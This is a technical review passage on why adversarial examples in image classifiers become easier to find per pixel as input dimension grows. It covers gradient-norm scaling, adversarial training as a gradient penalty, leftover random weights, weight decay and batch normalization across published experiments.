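The attack theorems show that an adversarial example exists at an L2 distance of about 1, and De Palma and colleagues show that a much closer one is unlikely. They call this a robustness guarantee because the L2 distance does not shrink as the image grows. But the perturbation is spread over more pixels, so the change per pixel shrinks as 1/√d. Larger images are therefore easier to attack under a fixed per-pixel budget.

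The guarantee is useful for its scaling, not its actual numbers. For d = 3,072 and a network that does no downsampling, the formula rules out a change of class with 90% confidence only within an L2 distance of 0.0008. The researchers acknowledge that their constants are not sharp. Downsampling weakens the bound further, by a factor of 32 for a network that reduces 224 by 224 positions to 7 by 7 before its final layers.

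The guarantee is much stronger for a single direction chosen in advance. With the same confidence and no downsampling, the input can move by 6% of its length without changing the predicted class. This distance is 3.4 for d = 3,072 and 24 for d = 150,528, so robustness to a fixed direction improves as d grows.

De Palma and colleagues checked the scaling by attacking 200 random residual networks at each input size, with ten random inputs per network. From about d = 100, the median distances in all three norms followed the predicted rates. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' gradient theorem does not cover residual connections, but they expected the √d growth to extend to networks that have them, and these results support that expectation.

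### What training could change

In a ReLU network without biases, the score equals the dot product of its gradient with the input, so the alignment argument for linear classifiers also applies to first order. If training made the gradient equally aligned with the input at every image size, larger images would be no easier to attack per pixel. Theorems about random weights cannot rule this out, because those weights are unrelated to the images.

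*Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang et al., 2022) extends the one-step result to some trained networks. In lazy training, a very wide network learns while each neuron's weights stay close to their starting values. The extension applies to ReLU networks with k hidden neurons in which each neuron's weight vector moves by at most a constant divided by √k.

Together, these small weight changes can change the score by a constant amount, which may be enough to fit the training labels. They have little effect on the gradient, which starts with a length of about √d when inputs are scaled to length 1, so an input step of about 1/√d still changes the predicted class. The result covers every network whose weights stay this close to their starting values, including any that adversarial training might produce, and the error rate under attack is at least 90%.

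The theorem requires a width between d^2.4 and a constant times exp(d^0.24). If that constant is 1, no width satisfies both limits until d reaches about 3 million. In experiments, Wang and colleagues found that accuracy under attack rose when they let the weights move further from their starting values. The theorem may therefore not describe networks whose weights change substantially during training.

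Dohmatob and Bietti (2022), in *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes*, also found that lazy training can reduce robustness. They studied networks learning quadratic functions from unlimited data and attributed the effect to badly scaled random starting weights.

Two small experiments measured adversarial distances after ordinary training. Daniely and Schacham trained networks of two to eight layers to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones, with the images scaled so that ‖x‖/√d = 1. For most of 1,000 images, they found an adversarial example within a few units. De Palma and colleagues found that training hardly changed the distance for MNIST images but cut it to about a third for CIFAR-10 images. They suggest that the CIFAR-10 networks, which were somewhat overfitted, may have relied on noise-like patterns. Both experiments used a single image size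 for each dataset, so they could not show how the distance changes with d after training.

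## Trained networks tested on resized images

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested whether the growth with √d survives training by training comparable networks at several image sizes. They used CIFAR-10 photographs enlarged to eight times their original width, and shrunken ImageNet photographs. They first checked, at a single image size, that the input gradient is a good guide to how easily an attacker can fool a trained network. In all of these experiments, they made some networks more robust than others through adversarial training, which to first order is the same as penalising large input gradients.

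### Adversarial training as a gradient penalty

In the form of adversarial training that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues analyse, the training loss for an image is the average of its loss before and after an attack:

training loss = ½ × [loss(x) + loss(x + δ)]

The perturbation δ is the strongest first-order attack within the budget ε on the network as it currently stands. Under an L-infinity budget this is the sign perturbation, which raises the loss by ε times the L1 norm of the input gradient g. Substituting that rise gives

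training loss ≈ loss(x) + (ε/2) × (L1 norm of g)

To first order, training on sign perturbations therefore has the same effect as training on clean images with a penalty on the L1 norm of the gradient g. If g = (2, −3, 6) and ε = 0.1, the attack adds 1.1 to the loss, and the penalty is half that, 0.55.

Under an L2 budget, the penalty applies to the L2 norm of g instead. This is double backpropagation, which Drucker and LeCun proposed in 1991 to improve accuracy on new data. The name refers to the two backward passes it needs, one to compute g and another to find how the penalty changes with the weights.

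Training on random noise adds only a second-order penalty, proportional to ε². This is consistent with the weak protection Goodfellow and colleagues got from training on noisy digits.

The equivalence holds only while the loss is nearly linear over the whole perturbation. It also doesn't show how easily training can reduce the penalty, which matters for large networks.

### Gradient norms and vulnerability at one image size

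Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks that each had six convolutional layers, with 64 output channels per layer, and a final fully connected layer. The networks differed only in the training method and its strength.

| Training method | What it adds to ordinary training |
|---|---|
| L1 gradient penalty | A penalty on the L1 norm of the input gradient |
| L2 gradient penalty | A penalty on the L2 norm of the input gradient |
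| One-step L-infinity training | Images altered by a sign perturbation |
| One-step L2 training | Images altered by a step along the gradient |
| PGD training | Images altered by seven steps of size 0.2ε from a random start |
| Cross-Lipschitz penalty | A penalty on the gradients of the differences between all pairs of class scores |

The researchers then attacked each network using PGD, changing each pixel by at most 0.5% of its range, or about 1.3 levels in an 8-bit image. Vulnerability rose with the average L1 norm of the input gradient. The curve was almost the same for every training method, so the average norm alone closely predicted a network's vulnerability.

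This is stronger evidence than a correlation alone, because some of the methods act directly on the gradient. Networks trained with a gradient penalty, without any attacked images, were about as robust to PGD as networks trained on one-step attacks of matching strength. PGD training gave similar trade-offs between accuracy and vulnerability.

A network can also appear robust because its loss is so flat that an attack has no useful gradient to follow. To check for such problems, the researchers attacked ten networks trained with the L1 penalty using several other methods, including DeepFool, which uses the gradients of the class scores instead of the loss. The measured vulnerability varied considerably between attacks, but for every attack it rose almost linearly with the average gradient norm.

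The researchers were surprised that penalising the L1 or the L2 norm of the gradient made little difference once they had converted the budgets with the √d rule. Across the trained networks the two norms were almost exactly proportional, so lowering one also lowered the other. One would expect this if the derivatives behaved like uncorrelated random numbers of equal variance.

The cross-Lipschitz penalty gave worse trade-offs at high strengths. It weights every pair of classes equally, whereas a penalty on the loss gradient gives little weight to classes to which the network assigns very low probability. The loss penalty therefore acts mainly on images near a decision boundary, where a small perturbation could change the predicted class.

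Early results on larger images were less clear. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) described the earlier evidence for gradient penalties as mixed and said they had not matched multi-step adversarial training. It estimated the penalty from small changes in the input, which avoids the second backward pass and made training on ImageNet practical. Training took 33 hours on four consumer graphics cards and gave results competitive with adversarial training.

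Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) ran a stronger test in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*. They trained a Swin Transformer, a modern image classifier, on ImageNet with an L1 gradient penalty and no attacked images, then evaluated it with AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, some of which do not use gradients.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at ε = 1/255 | At 2/255 | At 4/255 |
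|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| L1 gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% |
| PGD training at 4/255 | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% |

The penalty achieved more than 90% of the robust accuracy of PGD training with about 60% of the computation. The gap between the two methods widened at larger perturbation budgets, as expected if they are equivalent only to first order. However, the PGD network was trained at a budget of 4/255, and training it at a smaller budget might have given it a larger lead at that budget.

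The same penalty failed on a ResNet-50 with ReLUs, which reached 6.8% accuracy at 4/255. Replacing the ReLUs with GELU, a smooth activation function, raised this to 30.0%. Adversarial training worked with both, at 31.6% and 32.6%. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute the failure to jumps in a ReLU network's gradient when a neuron switches on or off. Training adjusts the weights using the derivative of the penalty, which does not account for these jumps.

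The CIFAR-10 networks also had ReLUs, and the penalty worked well on them, so the problem may appear only in larger networks or with stronger penalties. Even so, the ImageNet result is good evidence that small input gradients can produce much of the robustness of adversarial training. It covers only one image size, so it does not show how gradients change with d.

### CIFAR-10 images at four sizes

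To vary the input dimension d, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged the 32-by-32 CIFAR-10 images by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. They then trained one network for each combination of image size and PGD training strength.

Each network had eight convolutional layers with 64 output channels, and the number of parameters was the same at every image size. An ordinary filter would cover a smaller part of the scene in a larger image, so the networks used dilated filters, which skip pixels at regular intervals. At 256 by 256 pixels, for example, a filter reads every eighth pixel. Away from the borders, a dilated filter in the first layer therefore reads the same values as an ordinary filter in the original photograph.

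| Image width | Input dimension d | Dilation | Predicted growth of the gradient's L1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 3,072 | 1 | 1 |
| 64 | 12,288 | 2 | 2 |
| 128 | 49,152 | 4 | 4 |
| 256 | 196,608 | 8 | 8 |

Between the smallest and largest images, d grows 64-fold, so an L1 norm that grows with √d rises eightfold. The norm would rise 64-fold if the typical derivative did not shrink, and would not rise if the networks averaged the copies of each pixel.

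The PGD attack had a budget of only 0.08% of the pixel range, about a fifth of the smallest change that an 8-bit image file can record. That is too small to be a realistic threat, but it is useful for comparing networks, because a larger budget might fool nearly every network on nearly every image and hide any effect of image size.

After ordinary training, the average L1 norm of the gradient on test images rose linearly with √d, and vulnerability rose with it. Accuracy on clean images was the same at all four image sizes. The attacker therefore increased the loss more on larger images and changed the predicted class more often.

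Tanay and Griffin found almost no change in per-pixel robustness when they enlarged digits for a linear classifier. The difference suggests that these convolutional networks did not scale their weights to the larger images in the way the regularised linear classifier did.

Shafahi and colleagues proved that copying pixels does not change the best achievable per-pixel robustness, so the extra vulnerability must come from the networks and their training.

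This is good evidence for the √d trend in small, plain convolutional networks, with some reservations. Each combination of image size and training strength had only one network, so the error bars show variation over the last 20 rounds of training, not between separately trained networks. But the trend appeared at several training strengths, which makes it less likely to be an accident of one training run.

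The networks also contained batch normalization and max pooling, which the √d theorem does not cover, so their agreement with the predicted rate is an experimental finding about trained networks and does not directly test the theorem.

Two details suggest that training did more than scale up the initial gradients. The ratio of the L1 norm to the L2 norm was not exactly proportional to √d, which it would have been if the gradient were spread over the pixels in the same way at every image size. The link between gradient norm and vulnerability was the same up to 128 pixels, but at 256 pixels a given increase in the norm raised vulnerability slightly less.

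### How PGD training changes the trend

Stronger PGD training made the gradient norm and the vulnerability rise more slowly with √d, and when the training was strong enough, they no longer depended on image size. Accuracy barely changed at first, but it began to fall at about the strength where the trend had nearly vanished. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues estimated that strength as a training budget of about 0.0005 in normalised units, or roughly 0.01% of the pixel range.

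The researchers also plotted the networks' accuracy against their vulnerability. Without PGD training, the networks for larger images reached higher vulnerability at about the same accuracy. As PGD training became stronger, the curves for the four image sizes converged, so reaching a given level of robustness reduced accuracy by about the same amount at every size.

PGD training thus had roughly the same effect as shrinking the enlarged images back to 32 by 32 pixels would have had. On real high-resolution photographs, though, a network that uses the extra detail might do better than one that discards it first.

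The researchers built a set of about 80,000 images at 256 by 256 pixels by merging similar ImageNet classes into 12 broader ones. They repeated the earlier experiment on shrunken copies of these images and found that vulnerability depended on image size in essentially the same way. With PGD training, however, the networks achieved better combinations of accuracy and robustness on the full-size images than on the smaller ones.

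PGD training at full resolution worked better than shrinking the images first, presumably because the fine detail helped separate the classes. Higher resolution can therefore help a defender, even though it makes networks more vulnerable under ordinary training.

*Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) found a similar tension in much larger networks. It took networks adversarially trained on 224-by-224 images at ε = 4/255 and tested them at other sizes without retraining. The table gives the accuracy of the most thoroughly tested one, a large convolutional network.

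| Attack budget | 192 pixels | 224 pixels | 256 pixels | 288 pixels | 320 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.1% | 75.9% | 76.9% | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| 4/255 | 53.0% | 56.1% | 57.3% | 57.2% | 56.6% |
| 8/255 | 29.5% | 30.4% | 31.0% | 29.8% | 27.9% |

A larger image gives the network more detail but also gives the attacker more pixels to change. At 4/255, the benefit of the added detail outweighed the attacker's advantage up to 256 pixels, and even at 320 pixels accuracy under attack was slightly higher than at the training size. At 8/255, the attacker's advantage grew faster. Between 256 and 320 pixels, clean accuracy rose by 0.3 percentage points while accuracy under attack fell by 3.1 points.

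This comparison does not isolate the effect of d, because enlarging an image at test time also makes its objects larger than those the filters were trained on. Still, its results are consistent with the 12-class experiment, where a larger input also did not necessarily make an adversarially trained network less robust.

### Training images, test images and early stopping

The √d trend appeared on test images, where the average L1 norm of the gradients kept rising as training continued. On training images, the norm fell steadily after about 50 epochs and became the same at all four image sizes, even without PGD training.

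Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that a network's gradients tend to return to their large initial values away from the training images. They connect this with a 2018 finding by Schmidt and colleagues that robustness gained from PGD training carries over poorly to new images.

Confidence could explain part of the gap. The experiment measured gradients of the loss rather than the scores, and the loss gradient shrinks as the network becomes more certain of the correct class. Networks are usually more confident on images they have trained on.

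Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that in an adversarially trained ImageNet network, misclassified clean images had much larger loss gradients than other images. A higher error rate on test images would therefore raise their average gradient. But this cannot easily explain why gradients grew with image size in the CIFAR-10 experiment, because the share of misclassified test images was the same at every size.

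Vulnerability on test images also grew with the input dimension d. Rescaling a network's scores does not change its vulnerability, so some of this growth must come from the position of the decision boundaries.

On the 256-by-256 images, the error rate on clean test images kept falling throughout training, but the cross-entropy loss on the same images reached its minimum after 40 to 50 epochs and then rose sharply if there was little or no PGD training. This can happen when a network classifies more images correctly but assigns very high probabilities to its remaining wrong answers.

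Gradient norms, adversarial damage and vulnerability rose with the loss. The researchers compared the last 20 epochs with the 20 epochs that had the lowest test loss. The extra training could improve accuracy, but it made the networks considerably more vulnerable. Stopping early therefore acted as a defence, though it gave up the last few points of accuracy.

Growing scores would explain why the loss and its gradient rose but not why vulnerability did, so the decision boundaries must also have changed in the later epochs. Early stopping may help somewhat less in practice, because the researchers picked the best epochs using the test images, whereas a developer would have to use other data.

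### How far the linear approximation holds

These experiments support the first-order account. The average gradient norm correlated closely with vulnerability, and iterative attacks such as PGD followed the same pattern as one-step attacks. If curvature had determined which networks were vulnerable, PGD should have found weaknesses that the gradient at the original image did not predict.

In the same experiments, the loss was not linear over the attacker's step. Dividing the adversarial damage by ε gives the average slope of the loss between an image and its attacked copy. On the enlarged 256-by-256 images, this slope was about twice the L1 norm of the gradient at the original image. A first-order prediction would therefore have accounted for only about half of the damage, even at an ε of 0.08%. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that this nonlinearity may be why PGD training works better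 than training on one-step attacks.

Sotoudeh and Thakur's *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* presents the most direct challenge to the linear account. A ReLU network is linear within regions of its input space, and its gradient changes abruptly at the borders between them. The paper's algorithm finds every border that a straight line crosses.

The researchers examined lines from test images to adversarial copies made with FGSM and found that these lines crossed many regions. In one comparison of normally trained networks, the median line in the FGSM direction crossed 1.36 times as many regions per unit of distance as a line in a random direction. On average, the gradient along the line differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250%. The researchers concluded that the central assumption of the 2014 explanation is false.

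Both sets of findings can be true, because the effect of a perturbation depends only on the slope in its direction. The gradient of a CIFAR-10 network has 3,072 components, and most changes to it have little effect on that slope. Suppose the gradient at the image has roughly Gaussian components and a random vector 2.5 times as long is added to it. This changes the gradient by 250%, but it typically changes the slope along the sign perturbation by only about 6%.

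The doubling of the slope shows that real changes in the gradient are not random. But if the slope grew by a similar factor in every network, gradient norm would still be linked to vulnerability. Sotoudeh and Thakur's measurements rule out the stricter claim that the gradient at an image accurately describes the network all the way to the adversarial copy, but not the weaker claim that networks with larger gradients are easier to fool.

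The number of regions can also exaggerate how irregular a network is. In a separate experiment, Sotoudeh and Thakur added up the gradient of CIFAR-10 networks along lines from a black image to a photograph. For the smallest network, an exact answer required about 2,600 gradients, one for each region. Using only 92 evenly spaced gradients usually gave an answer within 5% of the exact one, so much of the variation between neighbouring regions averaged out.

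Networks trained to resist attacks also crossed up to five times fewer regions for the same change in input. They were therefore closer to linear, the opposite of what one might expect if linear behaviour were itself the weakness. A network can be close to linear and still respond weakly to a change in input if its gradient is small.

### Residual networks and real photographs

The networks in the resizing experiments were small by current standards and had no residual connections. Haldar and colleagues partly replicated the experiments on real photographs with ResNet-18, which has residual connections. They trained it to tell dogs from churches in ImageNet pictures at 64, 128 and 320 pixels per side, and averaged the results over 30 random seeds. The networks reached 99% accuracy at the end of training.

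The researchers then attacked the networks using PGD with per-pixel budgets of up to 16/255. Accuracy under attack was lower at higher resolutions. The repeated runs make this stronger evidence than one network per size would, although the task had only two classes. The experiment did not measure how the gradient norm changes with d, so it supports the direction of the trend but not the √d rate.

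Haldar and colleagues attribute the greater vulnerability of larger images to the growing gap between the number of pixels and the number of directions in which the images vary. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also found larger images easier to attack, across a wider range of architectures that included some designed for robustness.

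## Weights that the training data leave unconstrained

When a network's weights are randomly initialized, the L1 norm of its input gradient grows as √d, where d is the input dimension. This growth persists after training only if training leaves some of the randomness in place. In a linear model, gradient descent leaves it in place along every direction in which the training inputs never vary.

### Directions that gradient descent never changes

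For a linear model, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is the input x multiplied by the derivative of the loss with respect to the score. Each training step therefore adds multiples of training images to the weight vector w. If every pixel is measured relative to its average over the dataset, then any direction u in which the images never vary is at right angles to every image, so no step can change the component of w along u. Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, call such directions a "frozen subspace" of the weights.

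The weight vector's component along u adds nothing to the score of a clean image, so it does not affect clean accuracy. An attacker can still use it, because a perturbation along u changes the score in proportion to that component.

Tanay, Andrews and Griffin (2018), in *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations*, used this lack of constraint to make a classifier fragile on purpose. They trained a logistic regression model to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, then changed its weights by adding larger and larger multiples of the direction in which the digits vary least. The error rate on clean digits stayed at 2.0%, but smaller and smaller perturbations were enough to change the prediction.

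### Copied pixels with random starting weights

Suppose we replace each of the 784 pixels in a 28-by-28 image with a block of 49 identical copies, so that d = 38,416. Dividing each original weight equally among the pixel's copies would keep the per-pixel robustness the same, but gradient descent from a random start does not produce equal weights.

The copies in a block always have the same value, so each training step changes their 49 weights by the same amount. Training can change a block's average weight, but the differences between weights within the block keep their starting values.

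If training finds the same classifier, the learned part of the weights has the same L1 norm as for the small image. Random starting weights with variance 1/d have an L1 norm of about 0.8√d, which is 22 for the small image and 156 for the large one. The block averages account for only 1/49 of the variance of the large image's starting weights. The rest comes from differences between weights within each block, which training cannot change and which have an L1 norm of about 155.

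The table assumes a clean score of 3 and a learned part with an L1 norm of 22.

| | Original image | Copies, learned part only | Copies, with leftover starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input dimension d | 784 | 38,416 | 38,416 |
| Clean score | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| L1 norm of weights | 22 | 22 | 156 |
| Smallest per-pixel change that reaches the boundary | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.019 |

The norms, 22 and 155, do not simply add up, because the learned and leftover weights on a given copy often have opposite signs. With the leftover weights, the attacker needs only a seventh (1/√49) of the per-pixel change. The √d effect survives training, even though the classifier makes the same predictions on clean images with or without the leftover weights.

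Weight decay gradually removes the part of the weights that the training data leave unconstrained. It multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay strength. Training keeps restoring the learned part but not the unconstrained part, which after T steps has been multiplied by a total of (1 − ηλ)^T. With ηλ = 0.0001, the L1 norm of the unconstrained part falls from 155 to 57 after 10,000 steps and to about 1 after 50,000.

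Smaller starting weights also work. Dividing them by 100 reduces the L1 norm of the unconstrained part to about 1.5, and training can still increase the learned part to the necessary size. Smaller weights don't have this benefit before training.

A linear SVM keeps no weight components that the training data leave unconstrained, because its training objective penalises the squared L2 norm of the weights. Such a component would add to the penalty without helping to classify any training image, so the best solution sets it to zero, whatever the starting weights. This can explain why Tanay and Griffin found almost no effect of dimension when they trained an SVM on enlarged images, while a network trained on enlarged images by gradient descent can show one.

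The example does not apply directly to the convolutional networks that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained on enlarged CIFAR-10 images. Those networks used each filter weight at every position, so no filter weight belonged to a single copy. The networks' response to differences between copies must have arisen another way, perhaps in the pooling layers. Leftover weights in a linear model also add the same amount to the score gradient at every image, so they would not explain the gap the researchers found between gradients on training and test images.

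### Enlarged digits with and without weight decay

In *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits by copying pixels, trained a linear classifier at each size, and attacked each one with FGSM at ε = 0.1. The last column gives the share of the leftover weights that should remain, calculated from the learning rate of 0.01, the batch size of 128 and the 50 training epochs.

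| Image width | Weight decay λ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Leftovers remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | None | 92% | 54% | 100% |
| 56 | None | 92% | 18% | 100% |
| 56 | 0.01 | 92% | 53% | 10% |
| 84 | None | 92% | 5% | 100% |
| 84 | 0.0225 | 92% | 52% | 0.5% |
| 112 | None | 92% | 5% | 100% |
| 112 | 0.05 | 91% | 54% | Under 0.001% |

Without weight decay, the loss under attack grew somewhat faster than √d, rising to 2.4, 4.2 and 6.0 times its original value as the width doubled, tripled and quadrupled. With weight decay, it stayed within 6% of its original value.

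The researchers instead argue that a larger weight norm changes how the loss treats images at different distances from the boundary, and that weight decay corrects for this. Their experiment can't separate the two explanations, because weight decay shrinks the weights learned from the data as well as those the data leave unconstrained. Reducing only the initial weights would be a cleaner test.

They repeated the experiment with ReLU networks that had two hidden layers, using an iterative attack with the same budget. These are the accuracies under attack, averaged over five random seeds:

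| Weight decay | Batch normalization | 28 pixels wide | 56 pixels wide | 84 pixels wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 66.7% | 53.2% | 47.6% |
| No | Yes | 22.9% | 8.6% | 6.1% |
| Yes | No | Not reported | 87.9% | 87.9% |
| Yes | Yes | Not reported | 66.2% | 65.1% |

Galloway and colleagues argue that batch normalization confounded the resizing experiments of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues. In Galloway and colleagues' own networks, however, robustness fell as image size increased even without batch normalization. Batch normalization made the networks much easier to fool at every size. Weight decay nearly removed the trend with image size, with or without batch normalization.

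Leftover weights may partly explain why batch normalization makes networks so much more vulnerable. Batch normalization divides each neuron's signal by its standard deviation, to which the leftover weights contribute nothing. If the standard deviation is small, the division magnifies the leftover weights along with the learned ones. But batch normalization also increases vulnerability at a fixed image size. In one CIFAR-10 network, it raised clean accuracy from 87.9% to 88.7% but lowered accuracy under PGD from 52.9% to 35.7%.

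The researchers conclude that input dimension and vulnerability are not inherently related. Their results support this for copied digits, where ordinary weight decay removed the trend. However, they had to make the decay stronger as the images grew, so a developer who kept the same setting at every size might still see some effect. At 84 pixels, weight decay also lowered the ReLU networks' clean accuracy from 98.3% to 97.0% without batch normalization and to 93.3% with it.

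### A proof for two-layer ReLU networks

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved that unconstrained weights also make a simple nonlinear network vulnerable. Their network has one hidden layer of ReLUs, and gradient descent trains only the weights into that layer. The data lie in a linear subspace, as do the digits enlarged by copying pixels, which have 38,416 input values but occupy only 784 dimensions.

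Training changes the part of each hidden neuron's weight vector that lies inside the subspace, while the part perpendicular to the subspace keeps its starting value. The perpendicular part does not affect whether the neuron is active for a clean image, so it stays independent of the pattern of active neurons even after training. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had to assume a similar independence for untrained networks, but here it follows from the data.

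The gradient outside the subspace is a sum of these random leftovers over the active neurons. With high probability,

L2 norm of gradient outside the subspace ≥ √(½ × share of neurons active × share of directions unused)

For the enlarged digits, 48/49 of the directions are unused. If half the neurons are active, the bound is 0.49 and the typical norm is about 0.70. More training steps or more training images would not reduce that norm. The theorem concerns the L2 norm, but for copied pixels the leftover part of the gradient is spread evenly over the inputs, so its L1 norm is about 0.8√d times its L2 norm, which comes to about 110. The √d growth of the untrained network therefore remains in this part of the gradient.

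To show that the class changes too, Melamed and colleagues construct a perturbation from the unconstrained weight components of all the hidden neurons. To lower a positive score, it raises the input of every neuron that counts against the predicted class and lowers the input of every neuron that counts in favour. Any ReLU that switches on or off as a result helps the attacker. This isn't guaranteed for a gradient step, because the gradient includes only the neurons that are already active.

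The perturbation has the same direction for every image in the subspace, apart from its sign, and the length needed is proportional to the image's score. Scores cannot grow very large in a reasonable training time, because the slope of the logistic loss falls exponentially with the margin. When d is large, the perturbation is therefore much shorter than the image for images close to the decision boundary.

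This second theorem applies only when there are many more unused directions than hidden neurons. With the enlarged digits, it covers networks of at most about 60 hidden neurons, a limit that the gradient bound doesn't have.

The paper also proves that both remedies reduce the gradient outside the subspace. Drawing the starting weights with a variance of 1/(2d²) instead of 1/d keeps it below 1/√d, or 0.005 for the enlarged digits. Weight decay shrinks it by the same factor as in a linear model, (1 − ηλ)^T.

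The researchers tested the first remedy by training three-layer networks on MNIST digits projected onto a 32-dimensional subspace. Smaller starting weights in the first layer made PGD attacks harder, both outside the subspace and when the attack could use any direction, but made almost no difference to attacks confined to the subspace. This is good evidence that the leftover starting weights caused the extra vulnerability, although the projection forced the images to have exactly zero variance in the other 752 directions.

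### Vulnerability that remains after full training

Unconstrained weights matter less if training continues for long enough. Haldar and colleagues point out that when a network can separate the classes, the logistic loss keeps increasing its learned weights without limit, so unconstrained weights of a fixed size eventually become negligible in comparison. This can take a very long time, because raising the margin from 10 to 20 makes the slope of the loss about 22,000 times smaller. They accept that unconstrained weights can matter in practice but do not think they are the main cause of adversarial vulnerability.

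Their own explanation concerns the gap between d and the intrinsic dimension of the data. In their model, the data form several clusters, each with its own random offset spread across all d inputs. The offset is constant within a cluster, so the weights applied to it act like a bias. Because offsets differ between clusters, training can use them to tell the classes apart. An attacker can then imitate another cluster's offset by making small changes to many inputs.

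They proved that a fully trained two-layer ReLU network classifies typical clean inputs correctly but is vulnerable to perturbations outside the directions in which each cluster varies. As the gap grows, their upper bound on the L2 length of such a perturbation levels off, while their bound on its L-infinity size approaches zero. If the total length of the offsets stays fixed, the L-infinity bound falls roughly as one over the square root of the gap, up to a logarithmic factor.

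With the constants in the proof, the theorem applies only when the intrinsic dimension is more than two million. The paper's estimates for MNIST and CIFAR-10 range from 9 to 38.

The simulation gives better evidence for problems of realistic size. It used 1,000 training points with an intrinsic dimension of 100 and networks with 2,000 hidden neurons. As the input dimension d grew, unrestricted attacks relied increasingly on directions outside the data. With d fixed at 2,000, the networks became more robust as the intrinsic dimension rose.

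Making the initial weights 100 times smaller improved robustness only slightly, as did weight decay. Decay over 500 steps at ηλ = 0.01 would have removed more than 99% of any weight left over from initialization, so most of the remaining vulnerability must have come from weights that the networks learned. But the researchers built the offsets into the data, and the simulation does not show that photographs contain similar offsets.

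### Digits with grey borders

Haldar and colleagues found that grey borders made convolutional networks trained on MNIST easier to fool, even with perturbations measured in L2. They trained the networks for 10 epochs and repeated the experiment 30 times. The borders also reduced robustness to L-infinity attacks, both on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images.

A constant border cannot act as an offset that distinguishes the classes, so starting weights left over after training are a more likely cause. Enlarging the image adds no weights to the convolutional filters, but it does add weights to the fully connected layer after them. With a border three pixels wide, each neuron in that layer receives 2,048 inputs instead of 1,568, and many of the new inputs hardly vary. Training could also have turned the weights on the constant grey pixels into a bias, which an attacker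 could change by altering the border. The border experiment does not show how much each cause contributes, because the researchers varied the starting weights and the weight decay only in their simulation.

### When the variance is small but not zero

Fine texture and sensor noise make high-resolution photographs vary at least a little in almost every direction. Gradient descent can therefore change all the weights, but it changes some of them very slowly.

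In linear regression, each step multiplies a weight's distance from its best value by 1 − ηs², where s² is the variance of the data in that direction. The direction with the largest variance, S², limits the learning rate, since a rate above 2/S² makes training diverge. With η = 1/S², the share of the starting error that remains is:

| Standard deviation relative to the largest (s/S) | After 1,000 steps | After 10,000 steps | After 100,000 steps |
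|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% |
| 0.01 | 90% | 37% | Under 0.01% |
| 0.001 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Starting weights in low-variance directions can therefore last through an ordinary training run. Melamed and colleagues found that 216 of the 3,072 directions in CIFAR-10 hold 95% of the variance. Their average variance is about 250 times that of the other 2,856, so a linear model's weights in those other directions would typically take about 250 times as long to train.

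*Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* (Haldar, Xing and colleagues, 2024) later proved a similar result for logistic regression and two-layer linear networks. It assumes that the classes overlap in the high-variance directions and that only the low-variance directions separate them fully. The loss falls quickly at first, to a level set by the overlap. The time needed to reduce it further grows with the square of the ratio between the standard deviations in the high- and low-variance directions. A classifier can therefore be nearly perfect on clean data long before its decision boundary has moved to a safe distance from the data.

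To test this, they kept training convolutional networks long after the loss had fallen almost to zero. Accuracy under PGD continued to rise, and it rose faster with a second-order training method, which takes larger steps in directions where the loss is flatter. After 4,000 epochs on CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD reached about 60% at ε = 8/255, compared with the 47% they cite for adversarial training. It did not improve in networks with batch normalization.

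These figures may overstate robustness, because PGD has little gradient to follow when the loss is almost zero. Tanay and colleagues avoided this problem in their own experiments by rescaling the scores to keep the median confidence at 95%. Without a similar check, the CIFAR-10 result is weak evidence that long training makes a network robust.

Tanay and colleagues provide clearer evidence that low-variance directions can make a network vulnerable. They took a fairly robust network, trained with an L2 penalty on photographs of house numbers, and increased its first layer's response to the 32 directions in which the images varied least. Accuracy on clean images stayed at 92.0%, but the median L2 perturbation needed to fool the network fell from 1.5 to 0.067. The experiment shows that an attacker can exploit directions whose variance is small but not zero, though it does not show that ordinary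 training produces such large weights in them.

A training set can also leave directions unused because it is too small. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used about 80,000 ImageNet photographs with d = 196,608. A linear model trained on them would have at least 116,000 directions that no training image reaches. New photographs do vary in those directions, so any starting weights left there would also add noise to the model's scores on unperturbed photographs, which ordinary testing can reveal. Advani and Saxe found that a model with about as many parameters as training examples, or more, needs small starting weights to achieve a low error rate on new data. In *Minnorm training* (2018), deleting the weights in the frozen subspace improved a linear network's performance on test data.

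Haldar, Xing and colleagues cite experiments in which projecting images onto the directions in which they vary most did not make networks robust. It should have done so if unused directions were the whole explanation. The researchers suggest that the directions kept still differ enough in variance to slow training, but the networks may also have learned fragile features within those directions.

Adversarial training constrains the weights in both unused and low-variance directions, because attacked images can vary in all of these directions and so produce gradients that change the weights there. This fits the finding by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues that vulnerability no longer grew with image size after strong PGD training.

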